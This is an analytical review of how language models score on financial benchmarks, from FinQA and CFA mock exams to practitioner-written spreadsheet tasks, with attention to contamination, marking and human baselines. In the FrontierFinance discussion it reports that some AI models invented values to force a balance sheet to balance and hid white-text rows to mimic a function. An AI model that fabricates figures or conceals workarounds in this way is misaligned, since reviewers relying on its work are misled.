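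Fin-R1 beat its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, a model about a hundred times larger, on both FinQA and ConvFinQA. These two datasets supplied nearly 18% of Fin-R1's training examples. All five tests come from datasets that also supplied training examples, so the scores measure performance on familiar kinds of question rather than new ones. Liu and colleagues list the full FinQA and ConvFinQA datasets, including the test questions, as the starting point for their training data. If any test questions stayed in the training set, the gains would be partly memorisation.

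TAT-QA is a useful check because it isn't among Fin-R1's listed training sources. In Stanishevskii and colleagues' results, Fin-R1 ranks 15th of 31 on FinQA but 28th on TAT-QA. It correctly answered 13 more FinQA questions and 16 more ConvFinQA questions than DeepSeek-V3.2, but 30 fewer TAT-QA questions. The two models therefore tie on the public datasets partly because Fin-R1 was trained on two of the three.

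Training may have damaged Fin-R1's broader knowledge, but these scores don't show that it did. Although its Ant-Finance score fell nine points after the imitation stage and reinforcement learning recovered only five of them, a small model from 2024 may never have known enough to pass a CFA paper. Giving the same exams to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without Fin-R1's training would test this. Until that is done, the safest explanation is that training raised the FinQA score much more than it raised general financial knowledge. General models can have a large gap too. Mistral Small has almost the same scores as Fin-R1 on both groups.

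Other specialised models do better, though not as well as the leading general ones. ODA-Fin-RL-8B, a finance model not much larger than Fin-R1, scored 68.1% in Lin and colleagues' test, the best of five finance models but a point below GPT-4o and 17 points below the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Passing the CFA exams

The strongest general models now pass mock versions of all three CFA levels. Patel and colleagues tested models on 980 questions from recent mock papers. Level I consists of separate multiple-choice questions, Level II has several questions about each case, and Level III adds written answers about managing portfolios. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, passed the first two levels in their tests but failed Level III. All six newer models passed all three levels. The table gives the models' scores when they were instructed to reason step by step. The last column gives the number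 of correct answers on one Level III topic, measuring investment performance.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III multiple choice | Level III written | Performance topic, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 7 |
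| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 4 |

The pass marks are researchers' estimates, and the Level III result depends on which rule they choose. Patel and colleagues require an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written parts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), which uses 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock exams, assumes that a candidate at Levels II and III needs 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic. Under that rule, GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 would all fail the multiple-choice part of Level III because they scored below 50% in the performance topic. That topic has only twelve questions, which is too few for a firm conclusion, and it is suspicious that GPT-4 did best on them. Still, a candidate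 can reach a pass mark based on an average despite a serious weakness in one area.

Ethics is another weak area. At Level II, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions and would have failed under Patel and colleagues' rule with two more wrong answers. GPT-5 missed four. In one question, an analyst and his supervisor built a portfolio model for their own use and offered it to their employer, who turned it down. They then sold it to a pension manager and disclosed the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules by not getting written consent first, but the official answer is that neither had. GPT-5 had the relevant standards right but applied them incorrectly to the facts.

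Patel and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to mark Level III's written answers, and they warn that such judges tend to favour longer answers. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) reduces this concern. It found that several leading models reached a 65% pass mark on mock Level III papers whether people or a model marked the essays. Memorisation is harder to rule out because, although the mock papers Patel and colleagues used are recent and behind paywalls, reworded versions could still have reached the training data.

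Lin and colleagues' Level II scores aren't comparable with Patel and colleagues', because many of Lin and colleagues' questions lost the case description or table they depend on when the source material was split into single items. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 71.7% on their Level II questions, about 20 points less than the older Gemini 3.0 Pro scored on Patel and colleagues' exam papers. Of Lin and colleagues' 10,198 questions across all levels, 2,573 lack information needed for the answer. Among the complete questions, there were only 47 that all 17 models got wrong.

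Multiple-choice questions may also overstate models' ability relative to people's. *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) adapted problems from graduate finance textbooks into several formats and gave them to models and to people with finance degrees. On multiple-choice questions without images, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.0% and the people 92.1%. On calculations without tables, allowing a small rounding error, o1 scored 62.0% and the people 77.6%. Much stronger models have appeared since o1, so the 16-point deficit is out of date, but the difference between formats is still a reason not to assume that models and people with equal exam scores are equally able to solve the underlying problems.

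A pass is good evidence that a model knows most of the syllabus and can apply it to a written case, which is far more than FinQA or TAT-QA can show. It doesn't justify Patel and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level analysts. Employers can infer a lot from a person's exam result because someone who has learned the syllabus can usually also open a spreadsheet, notice that a file is missing and ask a colleague about it. Nobody has shown that these abilities go together to the same degree in models, and an exam supplies the facts, the question and often the possible answers. Tasks written by finance practitioners test more of the work that exams leave out. Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark is the largest of these exam collections, warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is safe to make investment, compliance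 or advisory decisions on its own.

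## Experiments that change one condition of the task

When a model scores 86% on FinQA and TAT-QA but 57% on CFA-style questions, the gap could come from differences in subject, question format or answer key. If researchers keep the model and the questions the same and remove only the page with the answer, a fall in the score has far fewer possible explanations.

Wrong answer keys also do less damage to this kind of comparison. Under the formula given earlier, if a model's true accuracy is *a*₁ in one condition and *a*₂ in the other, the difference between its scores is

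(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − *e*)

provided it repeats the keys' mistakes equally often in both. If 6.9% of the keys are wrong, a true fall of 30 points shows up as 27.9. The errors make the effect look slightly smaller, but they don't create it.

### Taking away the page

FinanceBench (Islam et al., 2023) tested GPT-4-Turbo on the same 150 questions in five ways. The table shows how many questions the model got right, got wrong or did not answer.

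| What GPT-4-Turbo received | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 14 | 5 | 131 |
| Search across all the filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Search within the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| The whole of the right filing | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| The pages with the evidence | 128 | 22 | 0 |

(The published table has 126 unanswered questions in the first row, but its totals require 131.)

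GPT-4-Turbo answered 46 more questions correctly when its search was limited to the right filing, and another 43 when it was given the whole filing instead of search results. Giving it just the right pages added only ten more. Its main problem was therefore finding the material rather than calculating with it.

Once GPT-4-Turbo had any documents, its number of wrong answers barely changed, so most of the lost marks were refusals. When searching all the filings, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 each got 29 questions right (19%), but Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers and GPT-4-Turbo gave 20, so a manager would much rather use GPT-4-Turbo, which more often declined to answer when it couldn't find a figure.

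The order of the filing and the question, which has nothing to do with finance, had an even larger effect. GPT-4-Turbo scored 79% when the whole filing came before the question and 25% when it came after. Claude 2's score fell from 76% to 37%. When the models were given only the evidence pages, the order made little difference. Some of the models' weakness on FinanceBench in 2023 therefore came from their difficulty with very long inputs.

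Newer systems do nearly as well on FinanceBench when they have to search for the evidence as when they are given it. GPT-5-mini in *AgenticRAG* loses only two points, but it searches and reads repeatedly, using about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

Giving a model the whole filing is no longer clearly the better option. *FinSAgent* (2026) reports that a strong long-context model with the full annual report gave fully correct answers to 64 of 143 FinanceBench questions (44.8%). That is far below GPT-4-Turbo's 79%, probably because the marking was stricter. Under the same marking, a system that planned its searches had an average correctness rating of 3.32, compared with 2.98 for the model with the full report.

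### FinQA questions without their page

One FinQA question asks what percentage of the shares a company bought back in the last quarter of 2012 were bought in December. Given the right table, a model only has to divide 102,400 by 619,314. *DocFinQA* (Reddy, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2024) pairs this question and 7,436 others with the full filings they came from, which increases the average length of the text from under 700 words to about 123,000.

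In one experiment, researchers cut each filing into passages of about 500 tokens, used search software to pick the most relevant ones, and gave the top one or three to a model. GPT-3.5 scored 67.5% with the original passage and 42.6% with the best search method. These two scores may come from different sets of questions. The 67.5% is listed with the results for the development set, the questions used for choosing settings, but according to a note, its passages came from FinQA's test set. The best search score on the development set was 40.7%, so the drop is about 25 or 27 points, depending on which search score is used.

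Most FinQA and TAT-QA questions must be rewritten before they can be used with a larger collection of documents. "What was the change in net revenue?" has one answer when it is asked about a given table, but thousands when asked about a collection of company reports. For *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues had four finance experts check 100 original questions from each of FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-DQA, a version of TAT-QA based on report pages. Without the page, only 11.8% of the questions had a single answer (15.5% for FinQA and 5.5% for TAT-DQA).

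So about nine in ten questions needed rewriting, and Strich and colleagues rewrote all 23,088 in their benchmark. They used Llama 3.3-70B to add details such as the company's name, its sector and the year of the report, and kept the original answers. The experts judged that 93% of the rewritten sample could stand alone. DocFinQA keeps the original wording, which causes less ambiguity there because the model already has the right filing. But a filing that covers several subsidiaries may contain a net revenue table for each, so some questions are probably still ambiguous.

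| Benchmark | Model | Right passage supplied | Best search | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocFinQA | GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 42.6 | – |
| DocFinQA | Llama 2 7B, trained on the task | 69.7 | 36.1 | – |
| T²-RAGBench | Llama 3.3-70B | 72.7 | 40.9 | 5.1 |
| T²-RAGBench | QwQ-32B | 73.7 | 41.0 | 5.2 |

Failed searches alone can explain these drops in accuracy. In DocFinQA, the best search software ranked the right passage in its top three results for 55% of the test questions. If GPT-3.5 had answered 67.5% of those questions correctly and none of the others, it would have scored 37%, which is lower than its actual score. The same calculation for Llama 3.3-70B in T²-RAGBench, where the search found the right page 49.4% of the time, gives 36%, also below the actual score of 40.9%.

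The extra marks probably come from figures that appear more than once. A company repeats last year's revenue in this year's report, so a model can find a correct answer on a page that the benchmark counts as wrong. Repeats should be more common in larger collections, such as the S&P 500 filings from 2001 to 2025 that systems search to answer FinQA questions in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025).

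Strich and colleagues also use an unusually lenient marking rule. It ignores minus signs and differences of any power of ten, so 50 counts as a match for 5. This avoids the scale and sign problems in FinQA's scripts. The rule is the same in every condition, so it shouldn't distort the comparison much, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how many answers an accountant would accept.

People also find the task harder when they aren't given the relevant page. Reddy and colleagues tested coworkers who had experience but weren't finance experts on 200 questions about especially long filings, and the coworkers scored 41%. FinQA's crowd workers, who had the page, scored 50.7%. GPT-4 scored 47.5% with search, but 23% when it went through the filing in large sections and extracted the relevant facts. The gap between GPT-4's score with search and the coworkers' score could be due to chance, and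 no finance professionals took this version of the test.

All of these models are old, and their software searched only once. *AgenticRAG* suggests that a current system would do much better, but its tests used FinanceBench and two benchmarks outside finance, not FinQA's questions.

### Comparing companies and years

Analysts rarely read one filing in isolation. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,500 questions that language models drafted and people checked. A third are about single passages from company filings, a third compare companies in the same sector and year, and a third follow one company over several years. The 17 models tested received all the passages they needed, so these scores don't depend on search.

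| | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the falls in accuracy as 18.60% and 14.35%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the average model's accuracy fell by 65% on comparisons between companies and by 50% on comparisons between years. The abstract also swaps the two figures, giving the larger fall for questions about several years. The averages in the table above come from the paper's full results, which show that comparing companies was harder.

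Fin-RATE is weaker evidence than the experiments with the page because it changes more than one condition. The wider questions are new and were drafted differently, with a model first summarising each filing and then writing questions from the summaries. They also come with three to six times as much text. The human experts scored 10 and 7 points lower on them, so the questions are somewhat harder for people too.

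Technical failures may explain some of the models' drops in accuracy. On comparisons between companies, the markers classed 1,517 of DeepSeek-V3's 2,500 answers as empty, irrelevant or off-topic, compared with 200 for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. A model that returns nothing may have hit a limit in the testing software rather than misunderstood the accounts. However, DeepSeek-V3 got only 8% of its remaining answers fully right, so its score is low even when the failures are excluded.

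GPT-5 is the important exception because its accuracy didn't fall. Web search probably isn't the reason, as GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it. But GPT-5's mistakes changed in a way that someone relying on its work would notice. The share of its answers that were incorrect, as opposed to incomplete, rose from 15% on single passages to 29% on comparisons between companies.

Fin-R1 ranked first before the change and scored 3.3% after it. This fits the earlier evidence that training made it good at FinQA's format, where every question is about a single page. Its first place is still surprising, given its poor exam results.

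Jiang and colleagues also removed the supplied passages from 500 questions of each kind, so a search method had to find them. With the best of five methods, GPT-5 scored 26.2% on single passages, 18.8% on questions about several years and 10.8% on comparisons between companies. A comparison needs a passage from every company, and missing one is enough to make the answer wrong. None of the methods let GPT-5 search again after a failure, so these scores may be well below what a system like the one in *AgenticRAG* could reach.

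### Adding steps

FinQA's exercises are short, so they give little information about long calculations. In *FinMathBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test whose questions differ mainly in the number of formulas. They collected 148 financial formulas, had a program choose random values that fit each one, and hid one value as the answer. A language model then used the remaining values to write a question in Chinese, and experts corrected the questions.

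A program makes a longer question by joining several of these and using the answer to one as an input to another. For example, a question could ask for the interest on a loan and then use that interest as a cost in a profit calculation.

If each extra formula only added another chance to make a mistake, a model that solves a share *p* of single-formula questions would solve about *p*ᵏ of questions with *k* formulas. The table compares this prediction with the scores of two models that wrote programs to do the arithmetic.

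| Formulas | Questions | GPT-4o | Predicted | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 81.8 | – | 89.6 | – |
| 2 | 271 | 57.6 | 66.9 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 194 | 41.2 | 54.7 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 57 | 19.3 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 64.5 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did much worse than predicted, so joining the questions added difficulty of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the prediction on questions with up to three formulas. It fell short on those with four, but there are only 57 of them and the margin of error is 13 points, so the shortfall could be chance. Ordinary mistakes on single formulas would therefore explain most of the stronger model's decline on longer questions.

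He and colleagues examined GPT-4o's 194 failures on three-formula questions. In 58 of them, the model had solved all three parts correctly when given them separately. The most common error was using the wrong formula, followed by picking the wrong value from the text. Some of the 58 failures would be expected even if combining the parts added no difficulty, because the models ran with a setting that makes their answers vary between attempts.

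The joined questions are also rather artificial, because the program links two formulas when the answer to one has the same unit as an input to the other, even if nobody would combine them in practice. An analyst working through a valuation knows why each result feeds into the next, which makes a wrong result easier to notice.

A more recent test suggests that short chains of calculations are no longer difficult for strong models. In *V-FiLLM*, Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026) generated tables for invented companies and questions with a controlled number of steps. A program calculates the answers, which rules out annotator errors. On questions with up to four or five levels of calculation, the open model Gemma-31B scored about 98%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 55% on the harder set. The number of steps still matters for some models, whose accuracy fell by up to 51% as the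 calculations got deeper.

### Changing the numbers

FinQA and TAT-QA have been public since 2021, so their answers may have been in a model's training data. Researchers can check for this by changing a number and seeing whether the model's answer changes with it. In the earlier invented example, sales rise from $1,000 million to $1,052 million, an increase of 5.2%. If a researcher changes the second figure to $1,087 million and the model still answers 5.2%, it is probably repeating a memorized answer rather than calculating it.

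Researchers have used this method on school mathematics. *VarBench* (2024) replaces the values in existing questions so that a memorised answer no longer helps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes questions that a model has answered correctly and makes two versions of each, one with a single number changed and one with only the wording changed. The reworded version is a useful control because a model that fails both may just be sensitive to phrasing.

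No well-known test seems to have changed a figure in FinQA or TAT-QA source pages to see whether models' answers change accordingly, though one may exist. FinQA would suit such a test well because each question comes with a program that could recalculate the answer. The researcher would also have to update any table totals and sentences that depend on the old figure. Otherwise the page would contradict itself, and a model might reasonably flag the inconsistency.

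The new numbers would also have to be plausible. He et al. included a fund with a subscription fee of 10.89%, when such fees are usually below 5%. Of the 34 models that used the fee in their answer, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. The question was new, so they changed the fee because it was unusual, not because they had memorised an answer. In a test of memorised answers, this error could be mistaken for recall. It is also serious in itself, because unusual figures are often the ones an analyst most needs to notice.

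The existing evidence is indirect. Without any documents, Llama 3.3-70B correctly answered 7.9% of the FinQA questions in T²-RAGBench and 3.7% of the TAT-DQA questions. A random number would be marked correct about 1% of the time, so the model knew or guessed some answers, but it clearly couldn't reproduce the dataset from memory. Strich and colleagues treat this as a sign that the questions can't be answered from training alone. It is a weak test of whether the model memorized the original FinQA, because they had reworded every question and because seeing the original page might help the model recall answers that it can't recall from the question alone.

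The tests with new numbers are better evidence that strong models can do the calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine in ten single-formula questions in FinMathBench, and Gemma-31B answered nearly every question about V-FiLLM's invented companies correctly. Neither model could have memorised the answers, so high FinQA scores are unlikely to come mainly from memory. But these tests don't measure how many points memory adds to a particular model's score, and those points could still decide which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

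Larsen and colleagues also altered numbers that the answer didn't depend on. They emptied some of those cells, filled others with absurd values, swapped rows between companies, or replaced digits with similar-looking letters, as bad scanning software might. Accuracy fell by up to 47 points, and the lookalike letters caused the largest drop. FinQA and TAT-QA supply tables as clean text, so their scores don't show how well a model would handle a badly scanned loan file.

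### The choices the researchers still make

These experiments come closer than FinQA to two parts of an analyst's job, searching for the right page and comparing companies. But the researchers still make most of the decisions an analyst would have to make. In Fin-RATE, they choose which companies to compare and which sections of the filings matter. Someone valuing a company has to decide which competitors resemble it, and a poor choice can ruin the valuation even if every later calculation is correct.

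Rewriting the questions in T²-RAGBench made the search test fair but removed a difficulty that analysts face at work. A manager who asks for "the change in net revenue" may not say which subsidiary or which year, and a good analyst works it out from the conversation or asks. None of these experiments lets the model ask a clarifying question or changes the request partway through.

The questions can also nearly always be answered from the material provided. V-FiLLM damages only cells that the answer doesn't depend on, so the right response is to ignore the damage. If the damaged cell held a revenue figure needed for the answer, the right response would be to stop and look for another copy of the filing. Every experiment asks for a short answer that a marker compares with a key, and no later work depends on that answer.

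## Tasks written by finance practitioners

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.9% of TAT-QA's questions correctly in Stanishevskii and colleagues' tests. On BigFinanceBench, whose questions come mostly from bankers and private equity investors, only 38.4% of its final answers were correct. The score is lower partly because the model must choose the sources, definitions and assumptions that TAT-QA supplies. The question writers also kept only questions that at least two existing AI systems had got wrong.

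### Starting from the analyst's question

FinQA's question writers started with a page and asked about its contents. Mateega, Georgescu and Tang (2025) object in *FinanceQA* that analysts instead start with a question about a company, look for the information, and estimate anything the company doesn't disclose. The *FinanceQA* annotators had worked at hedge funds, private equity firms or investment banks, and wrote questions they would find useful in their own work. The published scores are consistent with a set of 148 questions: 38 calculations from an annual report, 46 that also require an assumption, and 64 conceptual questions with no document. Answers receive no partial credit.

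One of the assumption questions asks for an estimate of the retailer Costco's variable lease assets. Its annual report gives the cost of these leases but not the assets. The expected solution assumes that costs and assets are in the same proportion as they are for Costco's operating leases:

variable lease assets = operating lease assets × variable lease costs / operating lease costs

OpenAI's o1 did best of the four models tested, with 48.7% overall. It scored 85.6% on the conceptual questions but got only one of the 46 assumption questions right, and no model got more than two. An analyst who chose a different reasonable estimate on those questions would also have been marked wrong. All four models are long out of date.

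Later benchmarks also make the model find its own documents. Finance Agent, from the testing company Vals AI, gives models tools for searching company filings and the web. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's first version, in 2025, had 537 tasks, developed with a Stanford lab and a large bank. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 48.3%, and ten of the 22 models scored zero on questions about trends.

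*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) contains 928 questions collected from 52 finance professionals and checked by 12 reviewers. The median answer is only nine characters long, but the scoring rubrics average 17 lines per question. Two model judges award points for each rubric line, based on the searches and calculations as well as the answer. Most of the team work at Rogo, which has its own financial-research agent.

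The longest tasks come from Kensho, a technology company owned by S&P Global. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks that each require a complete financial spreadsheet, such as a company valuation or a plan for a merger. In one, a private equity firm is considering buying the video game company Electronic Arts for $210 a share. The instructions fix the price and the terms of $18 billion in new debt. The model has to collect the historical figures, forecast five years of results, schedule the debt repayments, calculate the investors' return and write a slide presentation recommending for or against the deal. Any submission that uses the wrong filings scores zero.

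GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers 44 occupations. Five are in finance and insurance: financial analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers, securities sales agents and customer service representatives. OpenAI lists accountants and auditors under professional services. Experienced professionals wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done, and Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues released five for each (*GDPval*).

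| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model produces | Marking | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceQA | 148 | A number or short answer | Exact match | 48.7% |
| Finance Agent, first version | 537 | An answer from its own research | Share answered correctly | 48.3% |
| BigFinanceBench | 928 | A short answer and its derivation | Rubric, two model judges | 58.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 25 | A spreadsheet, sometimes with slides | Rubric, human graders on ten tasks | 70.9% |
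| GDPval, finance and accounting | About 180 | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 47.6% wins or ties across all 44 occupations |

### Dayforce's capitalised software

One BigFinanceBench question is about Dayforce, which makes human resources software. Its management reports an "adjusted" EBIT (profit before interest and tax), and the task is to determine whether this figure is overstated for someone who regards capitalised software as a real cost, and by how much.

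When a company capitalises the cost of developing software, it records the spending as an asset instead of an expense, then charges it against profit over several years as amortisation. If management adds the amortisation back when calculating adjusted profit, the cost never reduces adjusted profit. The analyst therefore has to find out whether Dayforce adds it back.

| Item, 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
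| EBIT under standard accounting rules | 104.1 |
| Add back: staff pay in shares | 156.6 |
| Add back: amortisation | 120.0 |
| Add back: other items | 29.8 |
| Management's adjusted EBIT | 410.5 |
| Subtract: software spending capitalised that year | 90.1 |
| EBIT with software counted as a cost | 320.4 |

The $120.0 million line is difficult because Dayforce's summary doesn't separate the amortisation of its own software from other kinds. The rubric gives credit for noticing this, searching other filings, and finding that $70.7 million of the total relates to capitalised software. A model that skipped the check might assume that the $70.7 million was still counted as a cost. To avoid counting the software twice, it would then subtract only the difference of $19.4 million and get $391.1 million. The reasoning is sensible, but the answer is $70.7 million too high.

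The rubric has 30 lines worth 91 points. The first ten, worth 17 points, cover such things as identifying the financial year, finding both profit figures and ruling out two of the three adjustments as places where the software cost could be hidden. FinQA would reduce the last step to a single operation:

`subtract(410.5, 90.1)`

This is no harder than a typical FinQA question, but a FinQA question would make clear which figures to compare. For Dayforce, the model has to work out without being told that it needs the $90.1 million figure, and that whether to subtract all of it depends on how amortisation is treated.

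A shorter item shows how an early mistake carries through to the final answer. The model must calculate how fast the yearly subscription revenue of Udemy's business division will grow, assuming that existing customers renew at the rate of Udemy's large customers and that new customers add $25 million. Current revenue is $527.2 million and the large-customer renewal rate is 97%, so next year's revenue is $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%. Udemy also reports a 93% renewal rate for all its business customers, and a model that used this rate would calculate a fall of 2.26%.

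That model would earn six of the 32 points, or 19%, mainly for its formulas. A model that did everything correctly until it made a slip in the last percentage would earn 22 points, or 69%. Marking only the final answer gives both zero, although a supervisor would have to redo most of the first model's work and could correct the other's in seconds.

### Final answers and rubric scores

Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues published both kinds of score for ten models, each of which attempted every question three times. The table includes seven of these models.

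| Model | Rubric score | Correct final answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 41.5 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5 | 38.4 | 20.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9 | 35.7 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0 | 26.2 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7 | 34.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3 | 6.6 | 15.7 |

The rubric and final-answer scores have a correlation of 0.94 across the ten models and rank 41 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order. Some of this agreement is built in, because the rubric awards points for the final answer (ten of the 32 in the Udemy example). The agreement is still evidence against the idea that marking only answers makes FinQA and TAT-QA poor guides. On hard questions, marking only the answers gives nearly the same ranking and costs much less. It also separates the three leading models better, since they are within 0.3 points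 of one another on the rubric but six points apart on final answers.

The two Gemini models are an exception. Pro's accuracy was 8.7 points higher than Flash's, but its rubric score was 2.3 points lower. The judges can credit only work they can see, so Pro may have shown less of the work behind its answers. Flash's more visible work might help a bank whose reviewers have to trace every number to its source, but not if its final numbers are wrong more often.

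The rubrics are most useful for locating mistakes. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues sorted the rubric lines into finding figures, choosing definitions and calculating. Models lost many calculation points, mostly because they had already used a wrong figure or definition, as with the 93% renewal rate. In attempts that earned every point for figures and definitions, nine of the ten models got between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. The models differed far more in how often they got every figure and definition right. Opus 4.7 did so in 440 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 181.

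This finding would help explain why so many models have similar scores on FinQA. FinQA supplies the page, which removes much of the work on which these models differ and leaves the calculation, on which they are nearly equal. The comparison is imperfect because models are more likely to get the setup right on easier questions. But when the researchers compared models only within the same question, the remaining differences between models covered about five points, while the middle 80% of questions differed in difficulty by about 50 points.

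### Human baselines

BigFinanceBench reports no human score, so it is unclear whether 58.8% is far below what a banker would score. Krumdick and colleagues did measure human performance. Finance professionals with two to five years of experience completed ten of the 25 tasks, taking 18.3 hours on average. Both the professionals and the models received the rubric in advance.

| Task | People | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | People's hours |
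|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger, Cisco and Splunk | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 20 |
| Merger, Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 17 |
| Linked financial statements, Merck | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 | 35 |
| Linked financial statements, Rackspace | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 | 35 |
| Debt-financed buyout, Electronic Arts | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 | 19 |
| Debt-financed buyout, Walgreens | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 | 21 |
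| Loan analysis, Carnival | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 7.5 |
| Loan analysis, MGM | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 6.5 |
| Valuation, AutoZone | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 | 11 |
| Valuation, Thor | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 | 11 |
| Average | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 18.3 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human on three of the ten tasks and took about an hour for each. On average, the people led it by 6.3 points, with a 95% range of roughly −1.6 to 14.1, and nearly half of that lead comes from Rackspace. With so few tasks, the lead could be due to chance. Their 15-point lead over Opus 4.6, with a range of about 5 to 26, is much less likely to be due to chance.

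Another problem with the comparison is that a finance expert marked the human spreadsheets, while trained annotators supervised by an analyst marked the models'. The annotators had finance degrees but were mostly familiar with templates, not with building spreadsheets from scratch. Their scores had a 0.965 correlation with the lead expert's, but a high correlation doesn't rule out one group being a few points more generous, which could matter when the gap is six points.

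The contents of the spreadsheets differed more clearly than the averages. People's spreadsheets were usually mechanically sound, with formulas linked so that changing an assumption updated the result. People were weaker on judgement, for example assuming that a cost would stay at a fixed percentage of sales despite a visible trend. The AI models were good at collecting figures and explaining the business, but they often typed in fixed numbers where a formula belonged, or linked a forecast to the wrong year. Some invented values to make a balance sheet balance. One built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard Excel function.

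A spreadsheet like that could show the correct return on the investment and still be useless when the buyer changes the price. Graders judged one of the ten human spreadsheets to be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. FinQA scores can't reveal this fault, because a FinQA calculation ends once it produces a number.

Model judges didn't reliably detect it either. Sonnet 4.6 marked all 25 tasks with the rubric and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5%. Comparing this with the people's 77.2% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 had outperformed them.

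*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between practitioners and three AI systems on 20 tasks from 20 financial jobs. The study scored their work using criteria taken from what practitioners in the same job usually include. The practitioners' documents averaged 73.7 points, against 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6 for the AI systems, but the margins of error overlap, and AI models did the marking.

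For its main results, GDPval uses blind comparisons instead of rubrics. Experts from the relevant occupation see unlabeled work from a model and a professional and choose the better one. In 2025, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons across all occupations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives Opus 4.1's win rate as 45% on Excel files but only 14% on plain text. These figures aren't specific to finance, and several generations of newer models have since replaced Opus 4.1.

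GDPval's results for single occupations are much less certain. Its public set has only five tasks for financial analysts. Using several graders per task reduces the effect of disagreements between graders, but five tasks is still a tiny sample. If a model tends either to win or to lose all the comparisons on a task, the margin of error on a 50% win rate is about 44 percentage points either way. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which suggests many of these comparisons are close.

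### Scores in November 2026

The results from BigFinanceBench and FrontierFinance predate the newest models. Vals AI has kept testing, but it has also changed the benchmark several times.

| Version | Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2025 | o3 | 48.3% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| 2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

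Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* reports that models improved significantly over the six months to May 2026 and did best on simple searches for facts and figures. The best score fell a month later because the benchmark had a new version, not because the models got worse. The rise between versions 2 and 2.1 also can't be attributed entirely to better models without knowing what changed between them. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. *Finance Agent v2* gives partial credit, and when it required perfect answers, every model scored below 46%.

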